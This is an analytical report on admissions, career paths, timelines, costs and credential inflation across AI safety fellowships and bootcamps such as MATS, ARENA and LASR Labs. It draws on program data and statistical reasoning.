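Some people reached Stage 3 by unusual routes, including through Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind and runs his own admissions process alongside the main one. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on an academic mailing list, about 32 candidates would first take part in a five-week online exploration phase, and he would then choose some of them for the full program. *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* describes the previous round, in which he planned to take about eight of 32. That round was open to people of all experience levels, and the announcement reported that five of his eight fellows in an earlier cohort had started with minimal experience of interpretability.

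MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* found 23 of Nanda's trainees among the Summer 2026 applicants.

| Group | People | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who passed the central score | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| Trainees who failed it | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Other empirical applicants who failed it | 892 | 0 |
| All empirical applicants in Stage 3 | 791 | 147 (19%) |

The central score made no visible difference to the trainees' chances. The zero for the other 892 people is unsurprising, since applicants who failed the score normally never reached the mentors. MATS doesn't define "trainee", and it thinks the eight may have come through Nanda's own process. If so, the comparison shows that a mentor trusted what he had seen of people's work over a language model's score of their applications. A mentor who didn't know them would not have done the same because of a line on their résumés.

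Nanda's judgment may also have helped some participants in his research sprint with another mentor. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Arthur Conmy planned to interview participants whom Nanda couldn't take.

With only 14 people, the true rate behind the 57% could easily be anywhere from 33% to 79%. MATS also concludes that the central score correctly placed the 14 below its cutoff, but it gives the cutoff as 0.00 and their average score as 2.12. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so it is hard to know whether these applicants were weak on paper or narrowly missed the cutoff.

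Another 14 people got into Stage 3 because they scored in the top 10% on the coding test. Streams ranked five of them, and none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest central scores. MATS considers this a clear success for the route, but the benchmark is very easy to beat because those regular entrants had an average central score of only 0.06. The coders averaged 2.55, slightly above the Stage 3 average.

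### Why nobody can put a number on ARENA or SPAR

MATS meant to collect data on how often its streams rank graduates of particular programs, such as the five-week ARENA program, but made a mistake in the form. People who ticked "research program" saw the follow-up questions for structured courses, and those who ticked "structured course" saw the questions for research programs. Only the answers of people who ticked both are reliable, so MATS left program names out of its analysis.

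Only the count of categories remains, and it could hide large differences between programs. If streams ranked 20% of the applicants whose only tick stands for ARENA and 4% of those whose only tick stands for a weekend course, both groups would still have the same count. The AUC of 0.525 is therefore evidence against rewarding applicants for the variety of their activities, but not evidence that every program is worthless in an application.

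A corrected form would help, but the results would still be hard to interpret. A mentor has already selected each SPAR graduate, so graduates would probably do better than average even if SPAR taught them nothing and no later selector had heard of it.

### Whether the favored applicants do better research

Predicting whom mentors choose is different from predicting who will do good research, as MATS's coding test showed. In MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test's AUC for admission was between 0.70 and 0.78 in cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, but its correlations with mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation, and a negative value means that higher scorers tended to get lower ratings.)

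Having a referee at a safety organization might be the same kind of sign. Only cohort 9.0 has data on both referee types and mentor ratings, and MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares the two for 86 fellows. Mentors rated the 32 fellows with such a referee 7.65 out of 10 on average, 0.33 higher than the other 54.

The next table compares these results with the Summer 2026 rankings. The last column shows how much higher or lower mentors rated fellows with each type of referee than fellows without one.

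| Referee's employer | Ranked in 10.0, with such a referee | Ranked in 10.0, without | Fellows in 9.0 with such a referee | Difference in mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 19.6% | 7.2% | 32 | +0.33 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% | 40 | −0.49 |
| Government or policy organization | 12.2% | 8.3% | 5 | −0.15 |
| AI industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | 21 | −0.33 |
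| University, other science or engineering | 9.7% | 8.3% | 9 | +0.52 |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% | 5 | −0.31 |

In one cohort, having an academic referee in machine learning was associated with a better chance of being ranked, but in the other it was associated with lower ratings. The nine fellows with referees from other sciences got the best ratings, but that group is far too small to base a policy on. MATS gives no margin of error for any of these differences. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of one point, which is a guess, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.33 between the 32 fellows and the other 54 about one time in seven.

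MATS also tested whether having a safety referee added any information to its reviewers' scores. Among 59 fellows with complete data, a statistical model using the reviewers' scores accounted for 18.3% of the differences between fellows' ratings (the explained variance). Adding the safety referee to the model left the figure at 18.3%. The reviewers had graded applicants partly on their motivation to work on AI safety, and having a referee in the field probably reflects some of the same interest.

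A referee could still help a selector who has no such scores and only ten minutes for each application. But the case for giving referees more weight at MATS is weak. In its May 2026 summary, MATS recommended pointing out safety referees to mentors in Stage 3 because having one was the best predictor of a ranking. That reasoning is circular, since it uses mentors' past choices to justify encouraging the same choices. The separate, more careful analysis of ratings recommends against relying heavily on referees to predict performance.

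### Range restriction

All these comparisons with mentors' ratings cover only admitted people, who are more alike than applicants as a whole. This narrowing, called range restriction, usually makes a useful measure look less useful than it is.

Suppose ten people apply to a program. The table shows each person's admission score and how well they would do if the program admitted everyone, where 10 is the best.

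| Admission score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

Across all ten applicants, the correlation between score and performance is 0.90. The program admits the four with the highest scores, and among them the correlation is exactly zero. Someone who studied only the fellows would conclude that the score was useless, even though the four highest scorers were also the four best performers.

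Something similar can happen with referees, because applicants can make up for one weakness with another strength. Suppose a program scores past work from 0 to 3, adds a point for a safety referee, and admits everyone with at least 3 points. Suppose also that total points predict performance perfectly, and that applicants with and without a safety referee are both spread evenly over the four work scores. Among all applicants, those with a safety referee perform one point better on average. Among those admitted, everyone without one has 3 points and those with one average 3.5, so the gap shrinks to half a point. The small difference of 0.33 in cohort 9.0 may therefore understate what a safety referee would predict among all applicants.

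MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.823 for the central score among all empirical applicants and 0.678 among those who reached Stage 3. Range restriction lowers the Stage 3 figure, while the higher figure is inflated because MATS used the score to decide which applicants mentors would see. Applicants with low scores seldom got a ranking partly because few mentors had the chance to rank them.

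Range restriction can also be used to excuse a measure that doesn't work. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the central score with a five-hour research engineering test from the stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together. Among the 87 people who completed the test, the correlation was 0.046. They had all passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation across the whole applicant pool may well be higher.

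Statisticians can estimate how much higher under certain assumptions. *Direct Selection*, a guide to such corrections, covers the case in which selection depends on one of two linearly related variables. If r is the correlation among the people selected, and the scores of all applicants are u times as widely spread as theirs, the standard correction is

corrected correlation = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

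If scores were twice as spread out in the whole pool, correcting for range restriction would raise the correlation from 0.046 to only 0.09. But with only 87 people, MATS's margin of error extends up to 0.263, which the same correction would raise to 0.48. So the correction alone would not make the central score look useful, but the sample is too small to rule out that the score is moderately useful.

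The surest way to test whether admissions scores predict how people will do is to admit some people regardless of their scores. Yale EA, a student group in the effective altruism movement, found no evidence after two years that its interview rankings predicted how engaged people became in its fellowship. It then ended up admitting everyone it interviewed one fall, which let it test the rankings on people it would otherwise have rejected. Admitting people regardless of their scores would be much harder to justify for a fellowship that pays $19,200 per person and has 20 applicants for every place.

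### Comparing people just above and just below a cutoff

An easier option is to compare applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff, as proposed in the audit of 17 programs. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used this method in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* to study recent PhDs who had applied for early-career grants in the Netherlands. Review scores are imprecise, so people who narrowly win a grant should be about as able, on average, as people who narrowly miss one. If their careers then diverge, the grant is the likely reason.

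Over the next eight years, applicants just above the cutoff accumulated more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, a difference of about €180,000. The researchers found no evidence that the winners did better in later competitions because of work the first grant had made possible. This suggests that having won a grant itself helped people win the next one. Part of the gap also arose because people who narrowly missed the first grant applied for further ones less often.

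An AI safety program could copy the design. ARENA, for instance, could score its applicants, keep the scores, and track the MATS applications of people on both sides of the cutoff. To separate the effect of the training from the effect of the credential, it would need to record three things for each group: how many apply, how they do on tests whose graders can't see a résumé, and how often streams rank them. If graduates do better on the tests, they probably learned something from ARENA. If the two groups do equally well on the tests and produce equally good work, but streams rank the graduates more often, the likely explanation is ARENA's name or a reference from the program.

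The main obstacle is the small number of people. MATS streams ranked 8.6% of all applicants in Summer 2026. If ARENA doubled that chance, a study would need roughly 230 people just above ARENA's cutoff and 230 just below it, all of whom later applied to MATS. That assumes the usual statistical standards of an 80% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. ARENA admits about 30 people per round. If each round supplied ten such people on each side of the cutoff, the study would need 23 rounds, and ARENA has reached its ninth.

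SPAR has more participants but no common cutoff, because each mentor decides separately. For every project, mentors would have to record the last applicant they accepted and the first they rejected, so that the study could pool those pairs. The 63 people on the Summer 2026 waitlist already provide a rough comparison group for measuring how MATS itself affects later job applications. Each was good enough for at least one stream to rank, and those who never got a place could be compared with the fellows who narrowly got in.

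## How many programs people take, and how long it takes

In the roadmap, a newcomer works through a bootcamp and probably several part-time programs before getting a full-time fellowship. Most people who reach those fellowships seem to have taken a shorter route. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows at nine "late-stage" programs, meaning ones that could lead directly to a job. Only 139 (21.5%) had also done another fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one before and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards, which implies 13 people did both.

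Clay's nine programs are MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, PIBBSS, Apart's fellowship, IAPS (an AI policy think tank), Talos Network (which prepares people for AI policy jobs in Europe), and Tarbell (which trains journalists to cover AI).

| Fellowship | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
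| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos Network | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

The rows add up to 665 profiles, 18 more than the total, presumably because people who attended two of the nine programs appear in both rows.

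MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it, while the reverse was true of ERA fellows. Clay concludes that ERA may be a feeder for other fellowships, even though it is about as competitive as most of them. That conclusion is based on 17 ERA fellows who did another fellowship afterward and eight who did one before. If the other fellowship were equally likely to come before or after ERA, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The MATS split is much harder to attribute to chance, but timing may explain part of it. Clay included current fellows, who can't have done a later fellowship yet, and MATS has grown quickly, so many of its alumni have had little time to do one.

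Clay also counted direct moves in either direction between pairs of programs. MATS and SPAR had 13, as did GovAI and ERA. MATS and AI Safety Camp had nine, as did GovAI and IAPS. MATS and ARENA had seven, as did GovAI and Talos. The technical pairs seem to follow the roadmap's levels, while the governance pairs connect fellowships of roughly equal standing. These counts are hard to reconcile with the table, since GovAI and IAPS have nine links but only four of the 12 IAPS alumni had done any other fellowship. The counts are safer to use as a ranking of connections than as exact numbers.

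Clay estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter noted that MATS had reported 446 alumni, about twice as many as Clay found, and suspected that the missing alumni were more likely to have left the field. Clay also warns that people are less likely to list junior programs on LinkedIn. Entry courses don't appear among the strongest links, and a fellow who had taken two BlueDot courses would probably count as having no earlier fellowship.

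The true share of fellows who had done an earlier program is therefore higher than 12.4%, but it would have to be much higher for the roadmap's sequence to describe the typical fellow. If only one in three fellows who had already done a bootcamp, part-time program or fellowship listed it, the true share would be 37%, and most fellows would still have got in without one.

The 647 people profiled all reached a late-stage fellowship, so the data leaves out anyone who has done ML4Good, ARENA and two rounds of SPAR and still gets rejected everywhere. People who are still trying to enter the field may well have taken more programs, on average, than those who succeeded.

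### Moves sideways and down

The roadmap puts ARENA before part-time research programs, but some people attend it much later. Of the 26 people who completed ARENA 8.0 in June 2026, ARENA lists eight as coming from AI safety work or fellowships. Some were independent researchers, and some had just finished another program. In the previous round, ARENA counted only three AI safety researchers in a cohort of 29, so the mix can change a lot between rounds.

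Six of the 26 finished the bootcamp with a full-time AI safety job due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before it began. ARENA therefore can't take credit for these jobs, although it includes them in what it calls "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool". Another six participants were in hiring processes, two of which came directly from participants being based in ARENA's London office. People who already have a job offer have little use for another credential, so the first six presumably spent five weeks there for the training itself, as Becker's theory would predict.

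Fellows' biographies include similar moves. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a former Intel engineer who had recently completed MATS and was interested in export controls as well as technical security. The second fellowship gave him a way into policy. One fellow in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* had attended ARENA and had already worked as a think tank researcher on AI evaluation and policy, although the fellowship is supposed to lead to a research job.

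### A route through the 2026 calendar

Even someone who gets into every program on the first attempt spends a lot of time waiting. The next table shows the timeline of a hypothetical applicant who takes ARENA, LASR Labs and MATS in the first rounds that fit together. The dates come from ARENA, LASR Labs' notices of its program dates and application deadline, and MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

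| Dates | What happens | Weeks in a program | Weeks applying or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2025 to January 4, 2026 | ARENA's deadline passes; a coding test, an interview and an offer on November 24 follow | | 11 |
| January 5 to February 6 | ARENA 7.0 | 5 | |
| February 7 to July 19 | LASR Labs' deadline is March 30, and offers come in May | | 23 |
| July 20 to October 16 | LASR Labs | 13 | |
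| October 17 to January 18, 2027 | MATS sends offers in early to mid-November | | 13 |
| January 19 to April 10 | MATS | 12 | |
| Total | | 30 | 47 |

The applicant spends 77 weeks on this route, 30 of them in a program. Some of the waiting is useful because people need time to leave a job or get a visa, and ARENA gives them about six weeks between the offer and the first day. They can also work, study or join SPAR while they wait.

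According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the extension typically starts about two weeks after the main program and lasts 6 to 12 months. The applicant would then finish in late October 2027 at the earliest, two years after applying to ARENA.

The deadlines also make it hard to use one program as a credential for the next. MATS's deadline for Winter 2027 was September 6, seven weeks into LASR Labs' 13-week program. A LASR Labs participant would have had to apply before finishing their paper, although their supervisor could already have given a reference. The timing was worse for someone at ARENA 8.0, because MATS closed applications for its autumn cohort on June 7, two weeks into the five-week bootcamp. An ARENA participant who finished the bootcamp before applying could not have started at LASR Labs or MATS until January, about 28 weeks after it ended.

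The invented applicant could have taken a faster route. MATS took applications for Summer 2026 until January 18, so the applicant could have applied during ARENA's second week and gone straight to MATS in June. That would have taken 44 weeks from the ARENA deadline to the end of MATS, 17 of them in a program.

Even one mentor's combined training and selection process takes most of a year. For Neel Nanda's Summer 2026 stream, MATS (2025) set an application deadline of December 23. The five-week online phase ended on March 6, and the 12-week research phase ran from June 1 to August 21. A successful applicant was in the program for half of the 34 weeks between the deadline and the end of the research phase. Most people in the online phase would learn in mid-March that they had to look for another program.

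A rejection can add more time than another program would. Someone who missed a place in MATS's winter cohort could apply again from December 17, but the summer cohort doesn't start until June 1, 19 weeks after the winter cohort's start. If seasons start four months apart, an applicant with a one in three chance of getting some fellowship each season will need three attempts on average, which adds eight months. MATS found that about 26% of its Summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Its first autumn cohort was part of a move to three cohorts a year, which should shorten the wait between attempts.

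Applying to several fellowships in the same season reduces the risk of getting into none, but nobody can attend two full-time ones at once. The winter programs of LASR Labs, MATS and GovAI all start within nine days of each other in January 2027 and end on April 9 or 10, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Anyone who wants to do two of them will have to wait at least until the next season for the second.

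### How long the move takes in practice

The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that moving into AI safety takes several months in the optimistic case and a year or more in the median case, but it doesn't give data for this or specify the starting point. The program calendars make the estimate believable, since two programs in a row can take ten months even without a rejection. They also suggest that "several months" is realistic mainly for people who need one program or none. Going straight to MATS for Winter 2027 takes 31 weeks from the application deadline to the last day, though a fellow could get a job offer before the end.

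Records of participants' careers are better evidence than program calendars, but no published record measures the time from a first program to a first job. The longest follow-up, BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, traced 342 participants in BlueDot's entry course through their applications, online profiles and a January 2024 survey. Eighteen (5%) were working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them, and 123 (36%) were doing so roughly full-time about two years later.

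Most of the participants had therefore not made the move after about two years, and some may never have wanted to. The 105 additional people include anyone who would have entered the field without the course. BlueDot also doesn't report when each person started work, so we can't use the figures to test whether the median was one year among those who succeeded. Even an accurate median for successful people would poorly predict the outcome for everyone who takes an entry course, because most of these participants hadn't made the move.

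MATS followed up with the 36 people who did its four-month extension from April to July 2024, and 18 responded about five months after it ended. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing PhDs, and three people (17%) had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and did.

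For these respondents, the main program, the extension and the follow-up period add up to about a year, not counting the application. The results are old and the sample is tiny. AI companies have since opened their own fellowships, and Anthropic has hired many of its fellows. But the follow-up shows that finishing a selective fellowship and its extension hasn't always led quickly to a stable job.

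Hiring can add a long wait. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article, is based on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. It describes one applicant for a job managing a small team who went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Most of the interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about problems in AI safety hiring, so their experiences may be worse than usual.

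Clay's data could give a better answer, because LinkedIn profiles usually list the month when someone started each position. A researcher could measure the time from a person's first fellowship to their first job and count the programs in between. Clay has offered to share the raw data on request. A first analysis suggested that about 80% of the alumni now work in AI safety, but Clay produced that figure quickly, using AI tools and subjective judgments about which jobs counted. The figure also doesn't show how long the alumni took to get those jobs.

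### Doing a second fellowship

Clay thinks it isn't "enormously efficient" for more than 10% of fellows to do another fellowship. All nine programs are meant to prepare people for jobs, and none is designed to be much more senior than many of the others. When a former fellow takes a place in a second program, someone who has never had a place may miss out. The second program may also spend weeks on introductions and basic training the fellow no longer needs.

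But a fellowship also gives people a stipend and a mentor while they change careers, and some people may need more than one three-month fellowship to do that. One commenter found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS, and compared this to students doing several internships before they graduate.

The 2024 extension provides some evidence for this view. Participants said they had only started to build momentum during the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. By the time MATS followed up, about 75% had published something, such as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS now offers a longer extension and arranges the funding itself, so some people who would once have needed a second fellowship can stay in the first one.

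The same follow-up also supports Clay's concern. Some participants were considering another round of MATS as their best realistic option, which suggests they needed a job more than further training. Another commenter on Clay's analysis asked how many people return mainly for the money. A grant might do as much good for those people as a fellowship, without taking a mentor's time.

MATS's new Residency pays for some of this time. One of its tracks, Bridge, is open to people who need longer to develop their research or are held up by "timing, visa, or hiring constraints". Getting in also involves a wait, however. Applications for early 2027 closed on October 31, and MATS plans to tell successful applicants by the end of the year.

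Nobody has asked the 72 people in Clay's data why they did another fellowship. Some, like the engineer who went from MATS to IAPS, were probably learning a different kind of work. Even if all these additional fellowships were wasteful, only about one fellow in nine did one, so the loss to the field would be modest. Waiting and repeated applications probably take up more of people's time.

### Studying the same material alone

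Some of that time could go into self-study. ARENA 8.0 participants estimated that learning the material to the same standard without supervision would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. ARENA taught that material in four weeks, which is 5.6 weeks shorter if the participants are right. ARENA's own comparison uses the full five-week program, which includes a final project week that the estimate doesn't cover.

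| Subject (one week each at ARENA) | Estimated weeks of self-study |
|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 |
| Evaluations of language models | 1.3 |

The average in the previous round was similar, at 9.4 weeks. These are guesses from people who had just finished a course they enjoyed, and none of them had tried the alternative. The low figure for evaluations makes the estimates more credible, because it shows participants didn't praise every part of the course.

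Waiting for ARENA makes little sense for a disciplined person who only wants the knowledge. ARENA 8.0 closed applications on March 8 and started on May 25. Someone who began studying the material full-time on March 8 would have finished in mid-May, at the pace participants estimated.

Many people aren't disciplined enough to study alone. One participant said ARENA's main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone. ARENA also provides teachers, a cohort, contact with researchers in the same office, and accommodation, while someone studying full-time at home has to pay their own rent.

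### What applicants pay, and who can't afford it

Taking several short programs in sequence can be expensive. If the invented applicant who takes ARENA, LASR Labs and MATS leaves their job when ARENA starts, MATS ends 66 weeks later. LASR Labs and MATS pay a stipend for 25 of those weeks, which leaves 41 without one, though ARENA covers housing for five of the 41. The invented engineer Ines avoided most of this problem because everything she did before MATS fitted around her job.

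Money is less of a problem for people who get the MATS extension. MATS pays extension fellows $7,680 a month, or about $46,000 over six months, and continues to help with their computing costs. The financial risk is greatest earlier, when people have the weakest evidence that they will succeed.

In *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a career changer describes starting a full-time transition in March 2025 and spending about seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships. Discouraged, the career changer began offering free help to existing projects instead, but recommends working for free only to people with enough savings. One commenter suggested keeping at least six months of savings beyond what a person plans to use, and preferably a year. With the six-month minimum, someone facing 41 weeks without a stipend should have enough for more than 15 months.

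Living like this is hardest for people with children or other dependants. Another commenter on the same essay pointed out that people with large student loans and no family support also can't give up paid work for "unstable short fellowships", and had seen some people feel pressure to quit their jobs or studies to prove their commitment. A commenter who needed a regular salary had led an AI Safety Camp project and organized mentoring programs part-time. That is slower, but people who are then rejected have given up evenings and weekends rather than the income they need for rent.

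Experienced professionals often have the most to lose. At least three interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting their families. Most interviewees reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and other preparation. One found that application forms that were supposed to take half an hour included several essay questions. Many rejected candidates received little or no explanation, so they couldn't tell whether to learn a new skill, describe their experience differently or try again.

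Each new program can also mean a new country and a new visa. LASR Labs helps participants get permission to stay in the UK. MATS provides J-1 visas for the United States but offers no visa support for its London office. A Portuguese engineer might therefore go to London for LASR Labs and then have to move to Berkeley for MATS, even if she would rather stay in London. Work tests that require several days in person are also difficult for applicants who live far away. MATS considers remote participation case by case, and lets a few exceptionally strong fellows work 20 hours a week for a proportionally lower stipend. People on J-1 visas can't work part-time.

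## Whether requirements rise as more applicants hold credentials

People benefit less from the time and money they put into these programs if their competitors have done the same programs. A credential that once made an applicant stand out may become one that most applicants have, and selectors may then ask for more. Sociologists and economists have studied this process in schools and universities since the 1970s. In AI safety, the number of applications has grown quickly, but so has the number of places, and there are few figures on how successful applicants' backgrounds have changed.

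### Credential inflation and positional goods

The sociologist Randall Collins gave the best-known account of credential inflation in *The Credential Society* (1979). American employers had come to ask for much more schooling over the twentieth century, and Collins thought only a small part of this change came from technology making jobs harder, which was a common explanation. In a 1971 article he cited an estimate that about 15% of the rise in American workers' education came from a shift toward more skilled occupations. Most of the rest came from rising education within occupations, as people with more schooling took jobs previously done by people with less.

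Collins compared degrees to a currency that loses value as schools issue more of it, because a degree helps its holder get a job partly when other people lack one. Students respond by staying in school longer, and employers with plenty of graduates to choose from raise their requirements. This can happen even if the job stays the same and employers don't believe the degree teaches anything useful for it.

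In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called something a "positional good" if its value to a person depends on how much of it other people have. He compared competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Hirsch treated education as only partly positional, because people also learn from it. ARENA graduates who understand transformers will still understand them when 500 other people do, but they may lose their advantage over other MATS applicants.

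### An example with 100 places

Suppose 1,000 people apply each year to a fellowship with 100 places. At first, 80 applicants have completed a bootcamp, and a few years later 400 have. The table shows an applicant's chances under two rules. A strict selector takes bootcamp graduates first and fills any remaining places from the other applicants. A milder selector gives each graduate five times the chance of admission that each other applicant has.

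| | 80 graduates | 400 graduates | 1,000 graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule: chance for a graduate | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| Strict rule: chance for anyone else | 2% | 0% | – |
| Milder rule: chance for a graduate | 38% | 19% | 10% |
| Milder rule: chance for anyone else | 8% | 4% | – |
| Milder rule: places that go to graduates | 30 | 77 | 100 |

Under the strict rule, the bootcamp guarantees a place at first. Later, nobody gets in without it, and three quarters of the applicants who have it are rejected. The milder selector always gives the bootcamp the same weight, but the result is similar. Someone who sees that 77 of the 100 new fellows did the bootcamp may conclude that it is required, even though four out of five graduates who applied were rejected.

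Going to the bootcamp still makes sense for each applicant. With 400 graduates and the milder rule, it raises a person's chance of admission from about 4% to 19%. But if everyone goes, each person's chance is 10%, the same as if nobody had gone. If the bootcamp takes five weeks, the 320 additional graduates spend a total of 1,600 weeks on it, and the fellowship still admits 100 people. Those weeks are wasted only to the extent that people went for the credential and learned nothing useful.

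The strict selector now has 400 graduates for 100 places and needs another way to choose among them. If it starts to favor people with a published paper, more applicants will try to publish, and papers can also become too common to set applicants apart. Adding places would reduce the need for another criterion, and with 400 places every graduate would get in again.

A credential can also lose value because its program changes. If the bootcamp grew from 80 to 400 graduates by accepting weaker applicants, a sensible selector would give the credential less weight. If graduates were only twice as likely as other applicants to be selected, their chance would be 14%. The 80 who could have met the original standard would lose the most, because selectors could no longer tell them apart from the other graduates.

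### Three reasons for a higher bar

Selectors may raise their requirements because more people apply for each place, because applicants are stronger, or because the work is harder. These causes can occur together, but they have different effects.

| | More applicants per place | Stronger applicants | Harder work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Falls | Can stay the same | Can stay the same |
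| Records of rejected applicants | Improve slightly | Improve clearly | Change little |
| Performance of those admitted | Improves if selectors choose well | Improves if applicants' skills have improved | May get worse on the new tasks |
| Effect of adding places | The bar falls back | The bar falls, but can stay above the old level | Some places may stay empty |

Asking for more because the work has become harder is reasonable and isn't credential inflation. The other two causes can produce inflation because they raise requirements without changing the work. The clearest sign of wasteful inflation would be applicants' records improving while their performance stays the same.

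Some hiring managers in AI safety think AI automation is raising the skill their jobs require. If AI agents write the code and run routine experiments, a junior researcher is useful mainly for choosing good questions and noticing when a result is wrong. In that case, selectors should test those abilities, and another certificate in coding would barely help an applicant. But the same tools help newcomers produce a respectable preprint with less skill. A selector may then ask for a better paper simply because papers have become easier to write.

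### Applications to ARENA

ARENA is the simplest case because its size has hardly changed. It received about 280 applications for its sixth bootcamp, about 370 for its seventh, and 571 for its eighth.

| | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 |
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| People selected | 31 | 34 | 30 or 35 |
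| Share selected | 11% | 9% | 5% or 6% |
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| With or pursuing a doctorate | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Already in AI safety | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Software engineers with over a year's experience | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Self-rated knowledge of neural networks, out of 10 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Self-rated skill with PyTorch, out of 10 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

For ARENA 8.0, the report gives both 30 offers and 35 people selected. The figure of 35 fits better, since eight of those people couldn't attend and 27 started. Applications didn't grow steadily. ARENA 5.0 had about 330, so the number fell before it doubled.

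The acceptance rate has roughly halved in three rounds, so there are more applicants per place, but the people who got in may not have been better prepared. ARENA 8.0 was the most academically senior cohort so far, but its participants rated their own starting skills lowest, including with PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. ARENA attributes the lower ratings to doctoral students from other fields who were especially aware of what they didn't know. The cohort also had fewer experienced software engineers, so some participants may really have known less about the tools.

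ARENA's main criteria did not change over the three rounds. For ARENA 6.0, it accepted four undergraduates because undergraduates had done unusually well in selection, and it wrote that academic seniority need not be a barrier. The additional doctorates in ARENA 8.0 may therefore be due more to who applied than to any new requirement. With fewer than 30 people in each cohort, a few participants can also change the mix. The cutoff score on the coding test would be better evidence of whether requirements rose, if the test stayed equally difficult.

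The growing number of people who already worked in AI safety is closer to what Collins described, because a bootcamp for newcomers becomes harder to enter when people with more experience also apply. But only the count for ARENA 8.0 includes people who came from fellowships, so the rounds are not directly comparable.

### Acceptance rates at MATS and Pivotal

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first round with open applications, 4.3% in Summer 2025, and 5.7% in Summer 2026. By these figures, entry became much harder over the first three years but has not kept getting harder since.

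An organizer at Pivotal believes the same is true more widely. Their rough guess is that acceptance rates at AI safety programs have stayed about the same for two years because the number of places has grown along with interest. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The organizer thought that the best applicants had probably become more exceptional, but that the weakest person admitted was about as strong as before.

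The best applicants can get stronger while the cutoff for admission stays about the same. If Pivotal admits 3.5% of applicants, 15 places correspond to about 430 applicants and 38 places to about 1,090. If both groups have the same mix of ability, the best of the 1,090 will usually be better than the best of the 430, but the cutoff for the top 3.5% will be about the same. However, the organizer offered this guess in a discussion that encouraged people to apply, and another participant had the impression that fellowships were getting more competitive every year.

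The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates anecdotally that the median full-time fellow arrives with a first-author conference paper or the equivalent, which suggests that the bar is already high. Even if the estimate is right, it describes 2026 and comes with no earlier figure, so it doesn't show whether requirements have risen. There are also many exceptions. Pivotal's past fellows, for example, range from first-semester undergraduates to software engineers with decades of experience.

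If a requirement is forming, it seems to be for research output more than for completed programs, since few of the fellows in Christopher Clay's data listed an earlier fellowship. In its analysis of mentors' ratings, MATS found that reviewers' assessment of an applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor across cohorts. This gives selectors some evidence for asking about publications, although the measure may become less useful as more people publish.

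The bar can also rise partly because applicants believe it is high. If people without a first-author paper read that most fellows have one, some of them won't apply. The next cohort will then contain more published researchers, even if selectors judge everyone as before. Similarly, Pivotal's organizer worried that promising people would see the 3.5% acceptance rate and give up.

### Flat scores from mentors

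Mentors have not given MATS fellows higher ratings over time, as they might have if fellows had become much stronger. Over cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, MATS reports average scores between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, with about 25% to 35% of fellows in each cohort counted as "high quality". Partly centralizing the review in cohort 9.0 produced no visible improvement. MATS concludes that the quality of a cohort depends more on who applies than on how it scores applications.

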